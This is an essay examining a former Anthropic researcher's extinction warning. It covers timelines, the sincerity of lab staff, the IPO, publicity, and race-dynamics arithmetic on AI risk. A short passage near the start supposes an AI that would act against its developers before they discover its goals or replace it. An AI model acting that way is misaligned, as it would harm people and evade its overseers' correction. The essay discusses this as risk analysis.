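Someone can accept all six claims and still reject Coxon's date, because extinction might come years after superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2028 to December 2030, and kills everyone after a fixed delay. If the delay is one month, extinction comes before the end of 2030 in nearly all cases. If the delay is two years, extinction comes by then only if superintelligence arrives in 2028, which is a third of the cases. If the decade ends with 2029, a two-year delay always puts extinction after the end of the decade.

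An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to wait, but also a reason to act soon, because its developers might discover what it wants or replace it with a successor that wants something else. No such system exists, so nobody can say which reason would matter more to it.

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 and AI kills almost everyone about two and a half years later, in mid-2030, just inside Coxon's deadline. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, superintelligence would come in mid-2029, and the same delay would put the deaths near the end of 2031. By November the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. If the whole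 timetable moved with it, the deaths would come in early 2030. In nine months, the implied date had moved nearly two years earlier, from after the deadline to before it.

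## Is the fear sincere, if they keep building?

Most of the researchers who say that AI could kill everyone probably mean it. Some people in the field said so long before it could help sell anything, and staff at Anthropic have repeated it in ways that embarrassed their employer. Coxon also claimed that executives are more frightened in private than they admit in public, but there is much less evidence for that. The companies have so far given up little compared with the danger their own people describe.

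Coxon expected readers to doubt him, so he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The doubt is reasonable, because the labs that warn about the technology also sell it and are making it more powerful as fast as they can.

### Does fear sell AI?

AI companies have themselves warned of the threat their technology poses to humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics see these warnings as "part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful". In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer government regulation. She had heard from many anxious readers, and from others who couldn't see what a company gains by saying that its industry is working towards human extinction.

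An AI company could gain from voicing this fear in two ways. Saying that its technology might end the world implies that the technology is very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Strict regulation can also protect large companies, because a firm with thousands of staff can afford safety tests that would ruin a start-up. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of models before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Vetting would probably burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic itself.

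But neither plan requires anyone to mention extinction. A lab can advertise its power by pointing to a mathematical proof or a newly discovered security flaw. It gains little by adding that its product may kill its customers and that it has no plan to prevent this, which is roughly what Hubinger wrote. A marketing department would have preferred him to say that the danger is real but Anthropic knows how to handle it.

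The political response was also much harsher than a company seeking convenient rules would want. Within about two days, Lichtenberg reports, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. A pause would stop Anthropic as well as its rivals, whereas vetting might hurt its rivals more.

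Tenbarge's charge is more convincing against companies than against the people in them. A company can benefit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold, by hiring worried researchers, letting them talk and gaining a reputation for seriousness. The staff may also find the belief flattering, because it means their work could decide whether humanity survives, and people are quick to believe things that make them important. That is a reason to trust their judgment less, but not to think they are lying.

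### The share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and two days later City AM reported that his warning was causing trouble for the sale. The sale went ahead ten weeks after the thread. The price of $83 a share was above the range Anthropic had announced and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17%, although US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

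Two months of headlines about extinction did not prevent a record share sale. They may not have helped it either, since investors had plenty of other reasons to buy.

We also can't tell from the price whether investors believed the warning. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. If that happens, her Anthropic shares will be worthless, but so will her cash, her house and anything else she might have bought. She can therefore ignore that possibility and value the company by what it will earn if people survive.

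The staff who backed Coxon in September couldn't know that the sale would go so well. If they owned shares, they were risking their own money as well as their employer's goodwill. At most companies, a department head who announced that the product might kill everyone would soon lose their job. That risk was probably smaller at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety (Fortune, 2026). Colleagues there may admire such candour, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same statement from somebody at Meta would be.

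### Who was afraid before it paid?

Shane Legg gave his estimate of 5% to 50% in 2011, and in February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Either man could have had a commercial motive, since Legg had already co-founded DeepMind and Altman helped to start OpenAI later in 2015. But in 2011, investors who heard a founder talk about human extinction were more likely to worry about the founder than about the technology. The philosophers who had made the argument before them had no AI company.

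Coxon seems to have been worried about AI before he began working on it. The most detailed evidence comes from a critic, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and is trying to build it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argues that Coxon was already afraid when he went to work at the labs, and that the press was wrong to describe him as a programmer who became frightened by his own work.

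According to Goertzel, Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". In 2022 he received a scholarship from a programme for people who want to improve the long-term future. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for it. The foundation is the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI the greatest threat to future generations. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Goertzel gives the award as $20,159, but he has the figure second-hand and calls it "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

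From this he infers that Coxon joined the labs to change them from inside, as the movement's career advisers recommend, and then chose when to act. The scholarship is poor evidence of such a plan. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, which doesn't fit a plan to help people who want AI to slow down. He had also tried energy trading before joining the labs.

Goertzel nevertheless thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and Coxon's research supports that. If Coxon was already worried about the long-term future in 2022, he did not invent the worry in 2026 to influence a company's share price.

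The same history makes him a less typical witness. If he was afraid before he joined OpenAI, his fear is not evidence that he saw something alarming there. It may also have affected which colleagues confided in him, because people tend to share their fears with someone they expect to understand. A colleague without that background might have spent the same three years at the same companies and heard much less about extinction.

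### Coxon's shares

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested around early November, less than two weeks before trading began. He gave up a stake in a company that investors would soon value at $1.5 trillion, though employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. Axios does not give the size of his stake. It contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years there, presumably with their stock already vested.

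He still owns equity in OpenAI, and his remark to Axios was carefully limited to Anthropic. If Tenbarge is right that fear raises the value of AI companies, he could profit from his warning. But he had publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on improving models. It is hard to think of a policy that would hurt an AI company's value more. The thread would have made him money only if investors focused on his description of the technology as powerful and ignored the rest.

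Besides money, Coxon could have been rewarded with attention and better job prospects. He had a Wikipedia article within a day, and Gizmodo remarked that he would have more career choices than the week before. But better-known researchers had resigned with similar warnings and reached a small fraction of his audience, so resigning would have been a poor choice for someone who only wanted attention.

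### Was the launch planned?

Coxon had planned at least part of the publicity for his post, although a man posting from a park bench to fewer than a hundred followers sounds spontaneous. Gizmodo reports that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted, and Forlini notes that he began a media tour the same day.

On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the site's summary to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. A source who, according to Pirate Wires, had direct knowledge said that DEY. had also booked interviews for the AI safety advocate Nate Soares in advance, at times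 that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

The summary cites only anonymous sources and includes no response from Coxon or DEY. Soon after the thread appeared, the newsletter Obsolete complained that the thread's success had set off conspiracy theories, but Pirate Wires made this more specific claim two weeks later, so the complaint can't count as an answer to it.

If the report is accurate, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a good reason to be more careful with anything that rests on his word alone. Some of the commentary that week would also have been less independent than it looked. A viewer who saw Coxon on one channel and Soares on another might have thought they had separately decided to speak up, when one firm had arranged both appearances.

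Planning the launch with a publicist would be little evidence of whether Coxon's fear is sincere. Someone who truly thinks everyone may die has every reason to want a large audience, and a publicist is a sensible way to get one, but someone who was pretending would want a publicist too. The planning also doesn't affect what Legg said in 2011 or what Hubinger wrote about his own department. Nothing in the Pirate Wires summary suggests that DEY. was involved in the replies from Anthropic's staff.

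### Are executives more frightened in private?

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers play down their fear in the press, but he named none of them. To confirm his claim, someone would need two statements about the same danger that the same person made at about the same time, one to a journalist and a more alarming one to a colleague.

Nobody has produced such a pair. Forlini asked for screenshots and emails, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom she quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Both mainly wanted proof of the companies' negligence rather than of private fear, but no document about private fear has come out either. The absence isn't suspicious in itself, because Coxon would probably have broken a confidentiality agreement by publishing his colleagues' messages and would certainly have lost their trust.

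Other people have said things that fit his account. Samuel Marks wrote that concern at the labs rises with seniority, and Amodei said that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long". Lichtenberg recalls that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 specifically to speak freely about the danger, so at least one very senior researcher had felt unable to do so as an employee. But Marks was not comparing what people say in public and in private, Hinton could speak only for himself, and Jan Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was about priorities.

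Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI contain one useful private message, and it counts mildly against Coxon. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email is gloomy, but no gloomier than the blog post Altman had published three months earlier, so his private and public views matched in 2015. They may no longer have matched by 2026, when he had a much larger company to protect and was calling the odds "very low".

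Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a clearer example of public understatement, though on a different subject. She told WIRED that she was no expert on effective altruism and had the impression that the term was outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. She may simply not think of herself as a member. But an executive who plays down a connection because it could make the company sound strange might well play down a fear of AI for the same reason.

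Private remarks aren't always more honest than public ones. In an office where everybody worries about superintelligence, a person may exaggerate their fear to fit in, just as they may understate it to a reporter. Even a leaked message reading "I think we're all going to die" would leave some doubt about what the sender believed.

For now, the main evidence that leaders hide their fear is Coxon's word. He was in a position to know, and readers who trust him can reasonably believe that some executives are more worried than they sound. But they can't tell from his testimony how many executives this is true of, or how much more worried they are.

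### Why build something that might kill you?

Coxon said people at Anthropic keep building because they feel trapped in a race. That can make sense even if their fear is sincere. Suppose a researcher thinks a superintelligence built by a rival would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, while one built by her own, more careful company would have a 10% chance. If one of the two companies is certain to build it, and the first to do so prevents the other from following, she halves the danger by helping her company win. She can therefore keep building it while fearing that it will kill everyone.

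The argument assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever she does. Let *q* be the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence if her company stops, perhaps because the rival feels less pressure or governments step in. The risk after stopping is then

(1 − *q*) × 20%.

That equals her own company's 10% when *q* is one half, so she should want her company to stop if stopping has a better than even chance of ending the race. One company probably doesn't have that much influence, but several companies and governments acting together might.

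It also assumes that winning keeps the second system from being built. If both companies build one and the two risks are independent, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%,

which is worse than leaving the rival alone. To avoid this, the winner would need some way to stop everyone else or to defend the world against their systems. A company with that much power is one of the outcomes that Altman and Amodei say they fear.

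Staff at two rival companies may each calculate that their own system is the safer one, and they can't both be right. Coxon thought that the people around him at Anthropic were sometimes too suspicious of OpenAI and China. If the two systems are equally dangerous, winning the race doesn't reduce the danger.

Even if her original estimates are correct, the argument can fail because building speeds up the race. Suppose that with two companies competing, both skip some safety work, and each risk rises by half, to 15% for hers and 30% for the rival's. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is

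0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%.

The risk would have been 20% if she had left the rival to work alone. Her company's system is still only half as dangerous as the rival's, but by joining the race she has made everybody less safe. She would need a two-in-three chance of winning to bring the risk back down to 20%.

The history of the labs suggests this is a real problem. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, so he helped found OpenAI. Amodei and others then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company. Each new lab may have been safer than the one its founders worried about, but each also gave the others one more competitor. Nobody can measure the effect, because nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without the new labs.

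An individual employee can justify staying more simply, because somebody else will probably do the work if one of Anthropic's thousands of staff resigns. They may also like the work, need the salary or expect AI to cure diseases. And people can keep doing something they sincerely believe is deadly, as many smokers do. An employee's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence about what they believe.

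Newport was more shocked by the staff who agreed with Coxon and stayed than by the resignation. His complaint is partly moral, and the race argument doesn't address it. A 10% risk is better than a 20% risk, but that doesn't give a private company the right to choose either for eight billion people who never agreed to it. Coxon made the same objection when he wrote about launching the endgame from Slack. This is a reason to think the staff are wrong to continue, but not a reason to think they are lying about being afraid.

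Newport also remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was presumably sincere but mistaken.

### What have the companies given up?

If lab leaders build only because others do, they should want an enforceable agreement that stops everyone at once, and they should be willing to make sacrifices to get it. Whether they act this way is a better test of their beliefs than whether they resign.

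By that test, Amodei has done less than he has argued for. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for gaining an extra year or two. In Part 2, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

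Anthropic gave something up by adopting these measures, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. But they would gain far less time than a year or two. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the six-week delay in training and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic would need between 120 and 180 such delays to gain a year.

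This is probably partly because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and so does everything at the other labs. The estimate shows how little Anthropic has slowed down, but it also supports the company's view that one lab can't achieve much by slowing down on its own. The estimate measures only time, so if the company uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

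OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That commitment is striking because OpenAI's stated aim is to automate AI research by 2028. But OpenAI gives up nothing until other labs join the agreement, and Brockman had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025 to oppose strict regulation of AI.

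| Measure | What it would restrict | For how long | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's suggested ban | All work that improves models' capabilities | Temporary, length unstated | Every developer |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
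| OpenAI's proposed limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | Until safeguards are adequate | Labs that agree |

Coxon's ban is the only one of these that would stop progress everywhere. It would hurt the labs less than it might seem, because they could keep selling their existing models and none would fall behind a competitor. Someone who accepts the race argument and puts the risk at 10% should find the ban attractive, provided it could be enforced.

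Amodei could reject a pause because he fears authoritarian states would keep building, and still be as frightened as Coxon. But his objection would be much weaker if governments could reliably check that nobody was secretly training a more capable model. Several of his co-founders had signed the July letter, which asked for tools for doing this.
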